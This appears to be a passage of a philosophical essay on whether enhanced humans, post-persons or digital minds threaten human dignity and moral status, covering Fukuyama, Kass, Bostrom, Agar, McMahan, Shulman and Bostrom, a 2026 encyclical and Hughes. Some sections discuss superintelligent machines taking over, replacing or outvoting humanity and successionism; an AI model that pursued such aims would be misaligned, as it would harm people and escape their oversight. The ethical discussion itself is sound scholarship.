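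These examples weaken Fukuyama's argument as much as they support it. Democracies deny children the vote and take driving licences away from people with dementia, yet hardly anyone concludes that humiliating them is less wrong. Equal dignity has survived large differences in legal powers. Fukuyama's rule is still alarming, because if ordinary adults compared with the enhanced as seven-year-olds compare with us, the enhanced could cite it to take away our vote. Ordinary people would then lose their authority, and perhaps more if moral status itself comes in grades.

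### Kass and the worth of limits

The bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics while Fukuyama was a member, doesn't think equality is the central issue. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), he compares people who worry that the poor will miss out on enhancement to diners who say the food is contaminated and then complain about small portions. He asks whether anyone would want to live in *Brave New World* even as an Alpha, a member of the top caste. He takes safety and coercion seriously, but thinks enhancement would still trouble us if it were safe and nobody felt any pressure to use it.

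Kass is partly concerned with how we come by our moods and achievements. Someone who gradually learns to cope with frightening things by facing them can understand how the effort led to the result, whereas someone who takes a drug to remove fear contributes nothing to the change and doesn't become brave. Kass also doubts that a person would know physics because a brain chip had downloaded a physics textbook.

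Kass also defends finitude. He asks us to imagine that everyone kept the body of a thirty-year-old until close to death. Sons would never surpass their fathers in vigour, and the old would have no reason to make way for the young. He thinks people who live as if there were always tomorrow would also lose much of the seriousness with which they now love and work. He concedes that it is hard to object when one person wants three more healthy decades, but he sees the harm when everyone makes the same choice.

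Kass's argument is about what makes a life go well, and people don't need to live well to have a claim on others' respect. A soldier who gets his fearlessness from a pill may be missing something that a brave soldier has, but he has the same right not to be tortured. So Kass could be right about finitude without having shown that enhancement threatens equal dignity.

### Habermas on designers and the people they design

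The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more directly concerned with equality. He worries that people who know that someone programmed their hereditary traits may feel less free to choose how to live. He adds that such knowledge might "undermine the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings" (quoted in Bostrom 2005, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*). A daughter can argue with parents who make her practise the piano and can later give it up, but she can't reject her genes in this way, and she can never choose her parents' traits as they chose hers. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already described such planning as a power of the living over later generations, who would one day be in bondage to the dead.

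Bostrom replies that if the parents had not chosen the daughter's genes, chance would have chosen them, and she would have had no more say. Good health and a wide range of talents would probably give her more choices. Later generations would also be less defenceless than Jonas supposed, because people with better technology than ours could undo our work if they disliked it. Bostrom recalls that in the 1970s some people predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they had been conceived in a test tube, and that the prediction proved entirely false. He adds that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a child might resent her "programmed" facility with the violin.

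Bostrom answers the worry about freedom convincingly. His answer to the worry about symmetry is weaker, because a person can have plenty of options and still resent that someone else selected her character to suit a plan. The comparison with test-tube children doesn't help much here, because their parents did not choose their traits. But the asymmetry Habermas describes is between a child and the people who designed her. Nearly all her fellow citizens would have had no part in designing her, so it is hard to see why they could not treat her as an equal.

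### Rubin and the missing goal

The political scientist Charles Rubin questions whether transhumanists have a stable idea of dignity themselves. In an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, also published in The New Atlantis (2008), he argues that they locate human dignity in our refusal to accept what nature has given us. On this view, we deserve respect because we solve problems and overcome ourselves. Rubin thinks the idea defeats itself. If dignity lies in overcoming whatever one is, then every improved condition is one more thing to overcome, and nothing is worth keeping. Kurzweil compares the gap between future minds and ours to the gap between humans and bacteria. If Kurzweil is right, Rubin says, we have no way of judging whether the future he promises is good. Rubin argues that progress requires a goal, and that because transhumanism "at the deepest level" has none, it can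 promise "only change".

Rubin adds that many transhumanists think of the brain as a machine and doubt that a core self makes choices. If they are right, the choice to remake oneself, which they honour, is probably not free, and there is probably no self to make it or be remade. He also expects their version of dignity to become aristocratic, with the enhanced treating everyone else with pity.

Rubin's own account starts from moral responsibility. He argues that people are born equal in dignity because each can judge and be judged, but that they earn different amounts of honour by what they do. His example is "Cat Man", who had himself tattooed and surgically altered to look like a cat. Rubin writes that society should tolerate Cat Man but need not respect him for being Cat Man.

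Rubin is persuasive about remote futures that nobody can describe. But some transhumanists don't base dignity on self-overcoming. In *Humanism for personhood*, the sociologist Hughes (2004) bases human value on the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, which people already have and could try to keep. More's nearer aims, such as freedom from disease, are also intelligible. Rubin's objection is therefore much stronger against open-ended transformation than against a longer life or a better memory.

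### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom's 2005 paper is the best-known reply to the bioconservatives. He separates the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who did it from the fear that posthumans would endanger everyone else. He also says "dignity" can mean a basic moral status, with an inalienable right to respect, or a kind of excellence that people have in very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses without taking any from us.

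Kass fears degradation, and predicts that once we have mastered our own nature, "Promethean man will become a contented cow". He cites *Brave New World*, but Bostrom answers that the novel's inhabitants are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted their intellects and feelings, whereas transhumanists want to enlarge both and would let individuals decide for themselves. Some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, just as some live unworthy lives now, but Bostrom thinks the remedy is education and persuasion rather than a ban.

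He is less fair to Kass on nature. He quotes Kass's remark that trying to turn a man into more than a man might be dehumanizing, as turning him into a cockroach would be. He then objects that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and professes astonishment that Kass takes the natural as a guide. But shortly before that remark, Kass himself had listed smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease among nature's gifts. Kass concluded that the "given" can guide us only if something in it is also good. The two men disagree about which parts of human life are good enough to protect, and listing diseases can't settle that disagreement.

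Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama is stronger. In a 2004 article, he identified three assumptions in Fukuyama's case: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would eliminate it. On the first, he says biologists find a constantly changing gene pool where Fukuyama sees an essence. On the second, he argues that we would surely not deny moral status to a visitor from space who had consciousness and moral agency just because she lacked something peculiarly human. One could define the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, but a better memory or a longer life wouldn't take that away. A writer in Reason makes a similar point about a gene for suicidal depression. Most people never have such depression and are no less human than Sylvia Plath, so it is hard to see how correcting the gene would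 make anyone less than human.

In the 2005 paper, Bostrom adds a historical argument. Fukuyama seems to assume that a society has a fixed amount of moral recognition, so that granting it to new kinds of person must take it away from someone else. Bostrom finds no evidence for this. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans without any "compensating shrinkage". He says a hunter-gatherer might already think us posthuman because of our cities, writing and much longer lives, yet these have not taken away our moral status.

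The remaining fear is of violence between posthumans and ordinary people. The legal scholar George Annas and two colleagues proposed in 2002 that governments treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They expected posthumans to see ordinary people as fit for "slavery or slaughter", and thought ordinary people might strike first. Bostrom doubts that people would split into two hostile species. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unmodified. He also points out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest tenth. He takes the fact that they don't as a sign that a well-organized society can hold together despite many possible coalitions of that kind.

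Posthuman dignity therefore need not come at the expense of human dignity, as much bioconservative writing had assumed it must. But the history of inclusion is a doubtful guide to whether the two would coexist in practice. Women and black people had the same capacities as those who excluded them, and they were included partly because fewer people believed otherwise. Enhancement would create real differences in capacity. It would also reverse the direction of recognition, since the beings with greater abilities would be deciding whether to go on respecting unenhanced humans.

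The example of the tall has a similar weakness. A tall man has no great advantage over a short one in court or at an election, and he needs many other people's cooperation to do anyone serious harm, so we can learn little from the comparison about beings who could do without us. Bostrom did consider someone who sets out to create a being able to take over the planet. He wrote that its maker would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative. In 2005 he could set this case aside as science fiction for the time being.

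Moral agency is also an awkward basis for defending everyone's equality, because infants don't have it and people with advanced dementia have lost it. Bostrom remarks in passing that the status of late-stage Alzheimer's patients should perhaps be decided separately. But Fukuyama was especially anxious to protect people like them, and he appeals to a genetic endowment shared by the whole species partly so that nobody has to decide their case separately.

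Bostrom's later essay *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008) draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai and concentrates on dignity as an excellence that comes in degrees and is not confined to human beings. Rubin's *Commentary on Bostrom*, in The New Atlantis, objects that Kolnai gives no grounds for thinking that more power would enhance our dignity, and instead suggests the opposite. In any case, people have this kind of excellence to different degrees, so it cannot be what makes them equal.

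### Leo XIV's encyclical

Fukuyama had looked for a foundation for equal dignity that people of any religion could accept, whereas Pope Leo XIV offers an openly religious one. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. The Holy See Press Office announced the new encyclical ten days later in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIV (2026) recalls the older letter's teaching that persons come before capital and profit, and John Paul II's view that wages reveal whether an economy treats a worker as a person or merely as a cost. He wants people to judge automation by the same question.

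The encyclical distinguishes four senses of dignity, as the Vatican's doctrinal office did in its declaration *Dignitas Infinita* (2024). In the declaration, every person has ontological dignity simply because they exist and God wills and loves them, and no circumstance can remove it. The other three kinds can be harmed. People damage their moral dignity when they use their freedom to do evil. Degrading living conditions harm their social dignity, and illness or despair harms their existential dignity when it makes life seem not worth living. Leo XIV also warns against making intelligence the measure of everything.

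Leo XIV criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism by name. Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch, explained that such ideologies look for salvation in total autonomy, machine consciousness and the overcoming of human limits. Some critics similarly call transhumanism a religion in disguise. The encyclical says these ideologies "give rise to new dependencies, exclusions, manipulations and inequalities". Leo XIV thinks that limits have a use. The National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* quotes a passage in which he writes that we can recognize the inviolable dignity of every person because we experience vulnerability, suffering and failure. Cardinal Fernandez (2026) said at the launch that the encyclical does not deny our desire to go beyond ourselves, but that grace is what truly makes this possible.

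The pope sounds like Kass on limits, but he has an answer to a question that Kass left open. If ontological dignity is truly inviolable, enhancement can't destroy it, and even a radically altered person would presumably keep it. The harm must then be to dignity in the other senses, or to people's readiness to see dignity in one another. But Leo XIV also writes that to give up the adventure of a limited life to overcome every limit "would no longer be to be human". That is closer to Fukuyama's view that changing our nature could make us lose what matters. It is not obvious whether a being who was no longer human in this sense would still have ontological dignity.

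Readers who don't share the pope's faith need another reason to separate worth from ability. Ordinary morality gives them some support, since hardly anyone thinks a hospital owes less respect to a man with severe brain damage than to a physicist. The usual explanation is that both are human beings. But this bases worth on membership of the species, which again raises the question of what would happen if someone altered the species.

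### A superior machine and an unaltered human body

If dignity depends on human nature, as Fukuyama holds, then a machine that outthinks everybody would leave it intact, provided nobody edits a gene or implants a chip. Every human being would still have the genetic endowment that makes up Factor X, because building such a machine doesn't alter anyone's biology. Accordingly, Fukuyama worried little about computers in 2002. He thought that information technology did relatively little harm and rightly got by with minimal regulation, and that the self-replicating machines Joy feared were among the easier threats to handle because the danger was so obvious. By 2025 he had admitted that the internet was far more disruptive than he had expected, and had called AI "really, really big", but he still considered biotechnology a more fundamental challenge than the internet.

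He did see one way a machine could threaten dignity from outside. If Moravec and Kurzweil were right that machines would become conscious, he wrote, this would prove that humans are essentially complicated machines too. He thought conscious machines were very unlikely, because nobody could explain how a machine would acquire emotions, which he considered at least as important to our dignity as reason. But even a conscious machine would not show that humans lack worth. A widow's grief, which neurons produce, would matter just as much if silicon could produce grief too. People might still draw the wrong conclusion, and Walker suspects that what they believe about Factor X may be all that counts politically.

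Hughes and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that an unaltered person would still have thought, feeling, conscience and moral agency, whatever capacities a machine had, and that a machine with these four capacities would gain the same moral standing. This is reassuring only if moral standing depends on a threshold and everyone above it counts equally.

Habermas's asymmetry between designer and designed would at first favor people over the machine, because people would design it. The asymmetry would return in its original form if the machine began to choose our children's traits.

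Kass has more to say about such a machine than Fukuyama does, because he cares about what people do as well as what they are made of. A machine that did most of the world's thinking would leave every brain intact but take away much of the activity in which Kass thinks people flourish. He expected technologies outside the body to be less of a threat because we can, in principle, notice their effects on us and stop using them. But a society that depended on its machines as completely as Kaczynski imagined would be unable to stop.

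If dignity does not depend on ability, no machine can take it away by being cleverer. This is the best protection that any of these writers offers against a superior machine, because it means that losing rank does not entail losing worth. A mathematician whom a machine outpaces loses only first place. Recognition is still at risk, meaning whether others act as though the dignity were there. It matters a great deal, since people who had dignity all along have been bought and sold. Even a sound argument for human dignity would not compel a superior machine to respect it. Such arguments have often failed to compel human beings, including Jefferson, who held more than a hundred people in slavery when he wrote his 1826 letter about saddles and spurs.

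## The argument that humans would become beings of lower moral rank

On a common view, people are equal because moral status depends on reaching a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer to others for what they do is a person, and a brilliant person counts for no more than a dull one. A superior mind would therefore have the same status as ordinary people, unless there is a second, higher threshold that only such minds can reach. If there is, they would outrank us morally in the way that most people think we outrank sheep, and could justly sacrifice us for their own good. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this is likely enough that we should refuse to create such minds.

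### What one species values

Agar first defended enhancement, arguing in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that parents should be free to enhance their future children so long as this enriched the lives open to them. His next book on the subject, *Humanity's End* (2010), is still fairly permissive. As Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar objects only to "radical enhancement", which would carry people far beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. He accepts moderate enhancement, such as giving a child the prowess of today's elite athletes.

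His case against the radical kind rests on what he calls species-relativism, the claim that what members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the argument in steps and supplies the first of them, which Agar leaves unstated:

1. Human beings should pursue what promotes or honours their own values.
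2. Experiences and ways of life that one species rightly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to our species.
4. So it may create beings whose lives lack value for human beings.
5. So we should not pursue it.

Posthumans might have splendid lives by their own standards, but Agar thinks this gives us no reason to want such lives. Bronstein agrees in *Book review* (2010), a review of *Humanity's End*. Bostrom hoped that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics, but Bronstein replies that few humans share the chimpanzee's pleasure in picking lice out of a companion's hair.

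Premise 3 relies on the biologist's definition of a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Agar expects the barrier between humans and posthumans to be mostly psychological. He imagines a time traveller whose honest dating profile competes with those of cleverer, more mature and more creative posthumans. Blackford doubts that this would divide people more than class and culture already do. He writes that ageless people might marry among themselves, much as wealthy people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off from everyone else.

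He also notes that Agar hardly uses the species boundary when discussing particular enhancements. Agar worries that people with very long lives would become more afraid of death and less attached to those they now love, but that could happen even if they still had children with ordinary humans. Human values don't clearly favour staying human either, since many people want to exceed their limits. Agar admits that people want longer lives and better minds, and fears that we would sacrifice other things we value to get them. His argument is therefore closer to Kass's than it first appears. It concerns what would make our lives go worse, and it depends about as little on the species boundary as equal dignity did on Fukuyama's shared essence.

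Agar doesn't claim that these losses are certain. He appeals to a precautionary principle, under which defenders of radical enhancement must show that the dark scenarios are avoidable. Following the philosopher Neil Manson, *The Species-Relativist Argument* points out that such a principle is only a template until someone specifies how bad the damage must be, how much we must know about its cause, and what remedy follows. Agar had not yet done so in the book's opening chapters, and a loose enough version would forbid moderate enhancement as well.

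*Humanity's End* raises a second worry, about people who remain unmodified. According to Bronstein, Agar thinks that people with centuries ahead of them would have good reason to test their medicines on unmodified humans, who have far fewer years to lose. Agar also asks whether this might be morally right. Fukuyama, who had earlier borrowed Jefferson's image of riders "booted and spurred" to describe such a relation between two groups, would probably call it oppression.

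### Whether anything ranks above a person

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that nothing has a higher moral status than a person. In his terms, a being has moral standing if it counts in its own right, and one being has higher moral status than another if it counts for more. He treated personhood as a threshold, which a being crosses if it can reason about what to do and take part in holding one another accountable. Being better at these things doesn't make someone more of a person. People already differ greatly in these abilities, and hardly anyone ranks them accordingly. So if somebody's practical reason improved beyond the present human range, Buchanan expected the result to be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He challenged anyone who disagreed to say what the higher threshold would be.

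Agar (2012) responds to the challenge in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. He uses a distinction that the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas drew between two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status, while above a weak one, very large improvements may change it but moderate ones don't. Agar's example is a language school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. The students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, yet they all get the same lessons, and there is still a class above theirs. If every human who has ever reasoned is in the equivalent of the intermediate class, we would observe exactly the equality that Buchanan describes. Our experience of human equality therefore can't show which kind of threshold personhood is.

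Agar also offers an explanation for why nobody can describe the higher status. If the status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings who lack that capacity will not properly understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can produce the key steps of the proof, however haltingly. Similarly, anyone who really understood the reasoning of "post-persons", his word for beings who rank above persons, could do some of it and would therefore be a post-person.

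This shows only that a higher moral status could exist despite our ignorance of it, so Agar adds an inductive argument. We recognize three levels of moral status: rocks count for nothing, sentient animals such as sheep count for something, and persons count for more. Practical reason, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit. Agar thinks it would be surprising if the small range we know contained three levels and the vast range above it contained none. He considers this a better basis for inference than the one available in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where researchers have to reason from a single inhabited planet.

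Agar's induction is weaker than he suggests. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can give reasons and answer for what she does. Each step adds a new capacity, whereas Agar's fourth level seems to add only more of the practical reason that persons already have. The series also has no natural end. If three levels are evidence for a fourth, four would be better evidence for a fifth, and post-persons would be as vulnerable to their successors as we are to them. That might give them a selfish motive to follow Good's rule about how to treat inferiors.

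*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) has a better account of how a fourth level could arise. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher then at Rutgers University, asks us to imagine "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right about merely improving the capacities we have. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged when evolution improved and combined capacities that animals already had, and something equally new might emerge from ours. McMahan suggests that supra-persons might have the strong kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have. Or they might actually experience another person's pain or fear while reflecting on it from their own point of view, which would equip them for moral action better than empathy equips us.

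McMahan also explains how a being could be better protected than a person whose life is supposed to be inviolable. He says most people do not believe in absolute inviolability, since they would accept the killing of one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others from murder. Suppose the number required is about a thousand. He finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one of us, and that it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 of us to justify killing one of them. Human beings in this example lose very little protection, and most would never notice.

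Buchanan draws a single line between moral ranks, just below human beings, and places nothing above us. McMahan says that this view "seems too congenial to be true", and he thinks it looks like conceit, or favouritism toward our own kind. The suspicion is fair, but people can draw a line in the right place for bad reasons, and McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

His main contribution is to show how little support the line has at present. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody would suggest doing this to a human with a severe cognitive disability, even one whose abilities are below the chimpanzee's. If ability determines status, this difference in treatment is hard to justify. If species membership determines it, posthumans might form a different species and claim a higher status on that ground. If differences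 of ability, however large, don't affect status among humans and supra-persons, then supra-persons would rank no higher than the most severely disabled human, and it becomes unclear what puts any of us above the chimpanzee.

Buchanan's threshold has the same weakness as Bostrom's appeal to moral agency. It protects ordinary adults against posthumans, but not the human beings who most need protection.

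### What a just superior could do to us

The second half of Agar's 2012 paper goes well beyond McMahan. Agar assumes that post-persons would behave impeccably and treat "mere persons", his term for the rest of us, exactly as we deserve, but he thinks we would still suffer.

McMahan considered only "supreme emergencies", rare cases in which killing someone prevents a catastrophe. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice brings a great benefit, and these come up all the time. We don't allow researchers to kill a human subject even for a very valuable discovery, and Agar sees two possible explanations. Killing the subject may be wrong because the subject can reason, which would remain true however many post-persons there were. Or it may be wrong because nobody involved has a higher status than the subject, which would stop being true once post-persons existed.

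Agar prefers the second explanation because of the sacrifices we already allow. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we conduct lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Monkeys are useful for this because they are our relatives, and humans would be useful to post-persons for the same reason. We should not expect to share in the results, either. If experiments on monkeys led to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. People whom post-persons sacrificed could not complain about the sacrifice, which would be legitimate, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings with such needs. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so the simplest way to deal with their needs is to avoid creating them.

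Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. He suggests that the harms might be worth bearing. For example, an ordinary person might reasonably accept a slightly greater chance of being sacrificed in a rare emergency in exchange for a cure for most cancers. Agar responds with the example of the monkey on the waiting list and leaves the matter to futurists who predict that there will be enough for everyone.

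*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also grants that a higher status is possible, but objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. The objection is natural, because if post-persons would count for more than we do, their good lives should weigh heavily in deciding whether to create them. Agar can leave those lives out only if we have no moral reason to create happy beings. Many philosophers hold some version of that view, but its strict form implies that we need do nothing about the effects of climate change on later generations. That is awkward for Agar, who uses climate policy as his model of sensible caution, though a weaker version of the view might be enough for his argument.

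He is also inconsistent about whose judgement to trust. In the first half of the paper he says that we should defer to cleverer beings about moral status, just as he takes mathematicians' word that 0.99 recurring equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him. In the second half he predicts those beings' conclusions from how we treat animals. But we may be treating animals wrongly. McMahan thinks the pleasure people get from eating meat is far too trivial to justify the animals' suffering, and a cleverer being might say the same about many experiments on monkeys. If so, our treatment of monkeys is poor evidence of what morality would permit post-persons to do. It is better evidence of what they would do, whether or not morality permitted it, if they turned out to be like us, and they would then be wronging us.

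### Minds that gain more from every resource

Even if Buchanan is right that nobody can outrank a person, a comfortable equality does not follow, because one being can have far more at stake than another of equal status. For example, a single dose of morphine should go to the patient in greater pain, but this doesn't imply that this patient's life matters more.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) develop this point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", which is roughly what Agar means by a post-person. They distinguish it from a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think engineers could build a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from every sacrifice than the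 rest of us lose. Nozick meant it as a problem for utilitarians, who seem bound to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

They describe nine ways this could happen. For example, computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It would need no food or housing. Its designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which make human pleasures fade. They might also give it pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Humans faced little selection pressure to develop such pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Digital minds could also copy themselves. All of this assumes that suitably built machines could have interests that matter in their own right, and the parts about pleasure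 assume that they could be conscious, which nobody has established.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 units of energy to divide each year among 500 people and 500 digital minds. A person turns one unit of energy into one unit of welfare, and a digital mind turns it into 50. If the aim is the largest possible sum of welfare, all the energy should go to the digital minds, which produces a total of 50,000. The people get nothing, even though a unit of their welfare counts exactly as much as a unit of digital welfare, because it takes fifty times as much energy to produce.

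Most people would reject that rule and give every being an equal claim. Each then gets one unit, and the people together get 500. If the digital minds double in number every year, there are 16,000 of them after five years. The same 1,000 units are then split among 16,500 beings, so each gets about 0.06 and the people together get about 30. If a person needs half a unit to stay alive, people are already starving after two years, when the equal share is 0.4. Equalizing welfare instead of energy would favour people at first, because they need more energy to reach the same level of welfare.

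| Rule for dividing 1,000 units | People's total at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of welfare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal energy for each being | 500 | about 30 | about 1 |
| Equal welfare for each being | about 980 | about 610 | about 47 |

Equal moral status therefore does not protect the human share. Under either egalitarian rule, people lose nearly everything within ten years, without anyone treating them as inferior. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the idea that one digital mind might outweigh one person with the idea that a great many of them might do so collectively. The example separates the two. The figure of 50 explains the first row of the table, but the second row would be the same if digital minds were no better than humans at turning energy into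 welfare. Copying alone is enough to produce that second result, and it is by far the most plausible of the nine paths, because any computer file can be copied.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to public policy. A universal basic income for people who have lost their jobs to AI would run out if fast-multiplying minds had an equal claim to it. In a democracy, those minds would soon have a large majority and could change the tax and property laws. To prevent this, people would have to favour themselves over beings of equal status or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the first policy looks uncomfortably like a doctrine of racial supremacy, but the second is easier to defend. They point out that if humans could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by making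 parents post a bond for each child's upkeep. Someone who made copies of herself might have to share her one vote with them. Such laws would apply to anyone who could multiply at will, so they need not imply that digital minds matter less.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by it, and they think ordinary people might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. But humans would be worse off until that wealth existed. In the example above, 0.01 per cent is a tenth of a unit shared among 500 people, and the energy supply would have to grow 5,000-fold for them to get back their 500 units. After that they would depend on an overwhelming majority of cleverer beings to keep the bargain. Shulman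 and Bostrom suggest designing most of the digital minds to want to keep it. This relation between designer and designed is the one that troubled Habermas, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and may as well choose ones with good consequences.

### Hughes and the line between enhancement and machines

*Humanity's End* criticizes four transhumanists: Kurzweil, Bostrom, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, and the sociologist James Hughes. Hughes had predicted that humans, apes and posthumans would one day share rights as fellow persons. Agar replied that nobody had explained how they would all come to recognize these shared rights, since chimpanzees still have no such protection. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still disagrees with Agar about enhanced people, as he has for fifteen years, but now believes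 that Agar described a real danger and blamed it on the wrong beings. Hughes argues that we have no obligation to create minds that will replace, absorb or govern us, and thinks AI companies are trying to do almost exactly that. He rejects successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. He argues that we can admit new kinds of beings to the moral community without allowing them to kill or subjugate its existing members.

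Hughes distinguishes enhanced humans from superintelligent machines by how each comes about. People have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without turning into a new species with interests of its own. He imagines a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate and fund. In his view, superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, and even their makers do not understand them.

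Moderate enhancements can add up to a radical change. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, recommends reaching posthumanity by having each generation enhance itself moderately and treat the result as the new normal. If every generation raised some ability by a fifth, the tenth would have about six times the ability of the people who started. To spare anyone a sudden transformation, Brennan would apply many of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in infancy, and would count as radical only what changes a person greatly after about the age of two. People who changed in this way could keep their sense of who they are, and a society that changed together might never notice a break. But members of a family that had declined every enhancement would meet people about six times as able as themselves, and would find no comfort in the gap having opened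 gradually over three centuries.

Gradual change thus answers Agar's fears about what enhancement would do to the enhanced, but it protects the people left behind only if there are few of them. Hughes trusts democracies to distribute the treatments fairly. Bronstein was much less hopeful in 2010, pointing out that the world's poor often cannot get treatment even for malaria. Hughes also gives a reason for doubt when he argues that Agar got the timing wrong because billionaires are already hostile posthumans, whose money buys them surveillance, political influence and control over information. If wealth alone can make people see their interests as separate from everyone else's, then family ties and membership of the same species do not guarantee the solidarity on which Hughes relies.

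Hughes also draws too sharp a line on the machine side. AI companies improve their models version by version and train them on an enormous amount of human writing. An uploaded person would run on a computer and might still love the same children. In the same essay, Hughes gives a better test than continuity when he says that the moral community should admit beings who are prepared to live with us in rough equality and under moral codes that each side can understand. That test could exclude a posthuman at the end of Brennan's long series and admit a machine. Hughes more or less accepts that a machine could qualify, since he allows that some might earn citizenship, though he thinks an elephant with an enhanced mind is a likelier candidate.

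His two cases do differ in how fast the minds can multiply, though he hardly mentions this. The woman in his example takes nine months to have a child and many years to bring it up, however many implants she has, so enhanced people could not swamp everyone else's claims in five years as the digital minds do in the energy example. Uploaded people could, because they can copy themselves. The important distinction on this point is therefore whether a mind can copy itself, which puts some former humans in the same group as the machines.

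Hughes proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machine minds. A democratic state would decide whether to allow self-willed AI to emerge at all, examine the values and behaviour of any machines with genuine interests, and extend their legal rights as they earned its trust. He is aware of the irony, since he favours very open borders for human beings. The policy is sensible, but it would also need a limit on copying, because it assesses machines individually. If an admitted machine could make a million copies of itself overnight, each with a vote and a claim to a basic income, its good character would not protect the human share of votes and income.

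## The argument that these visions already belittle human beings

The losses described so far all depend on a future event, whether someone builds the superior machine, alters the genes or copies the mind. Another group of critics thinks the harm has already begun, because enthusiasts describe people as slow, forgetful and mortal machines that better machines will soon overtake. People who accept this description may start to treat themselves and others accordingly, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. People would still have their dignity, but they might stop recognizing it in themselves and others.

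### Promethean shame

The oldest version of this argument comes from Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent part of his exile as a factory worker in the United States. In *L'obsolescence de l'homme*, the French edition of his German book, Anders (1956) reproduces his diary from March 1942, when he visited a technical exhibition in California with a companion he calls T. As soon as one of the most complex machines started running, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy tools into refined company. He did not speak again until they were far from the exhibition.

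Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire. He defined it as the shame people feel at the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. In Anders's view, T. was ashamed that he owed his existence to the blind old process of procreation and birth, while engineers had calculated every detail of the machines. T. wanted to be a product because he thought products were better. The self-made man of the nineteenth century had also wanted to be a product, but his own, because he was too proud to owe himself to anyone else.

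Some of the people Anders read the diary to objected that we should be proud of machines because we built them. Anders replied that 99 per cent of us did not build them, and that factory workers do such small parts of the work that they cannot see themselves in the result. Others thought he was repeating the familiar complaint that modern life turns people into things. Anders answered that T. had gone further, because he was ashamed of *not* being a thing. In Anders's view, T. had taken the machines' side and despised himself as they would if they could.

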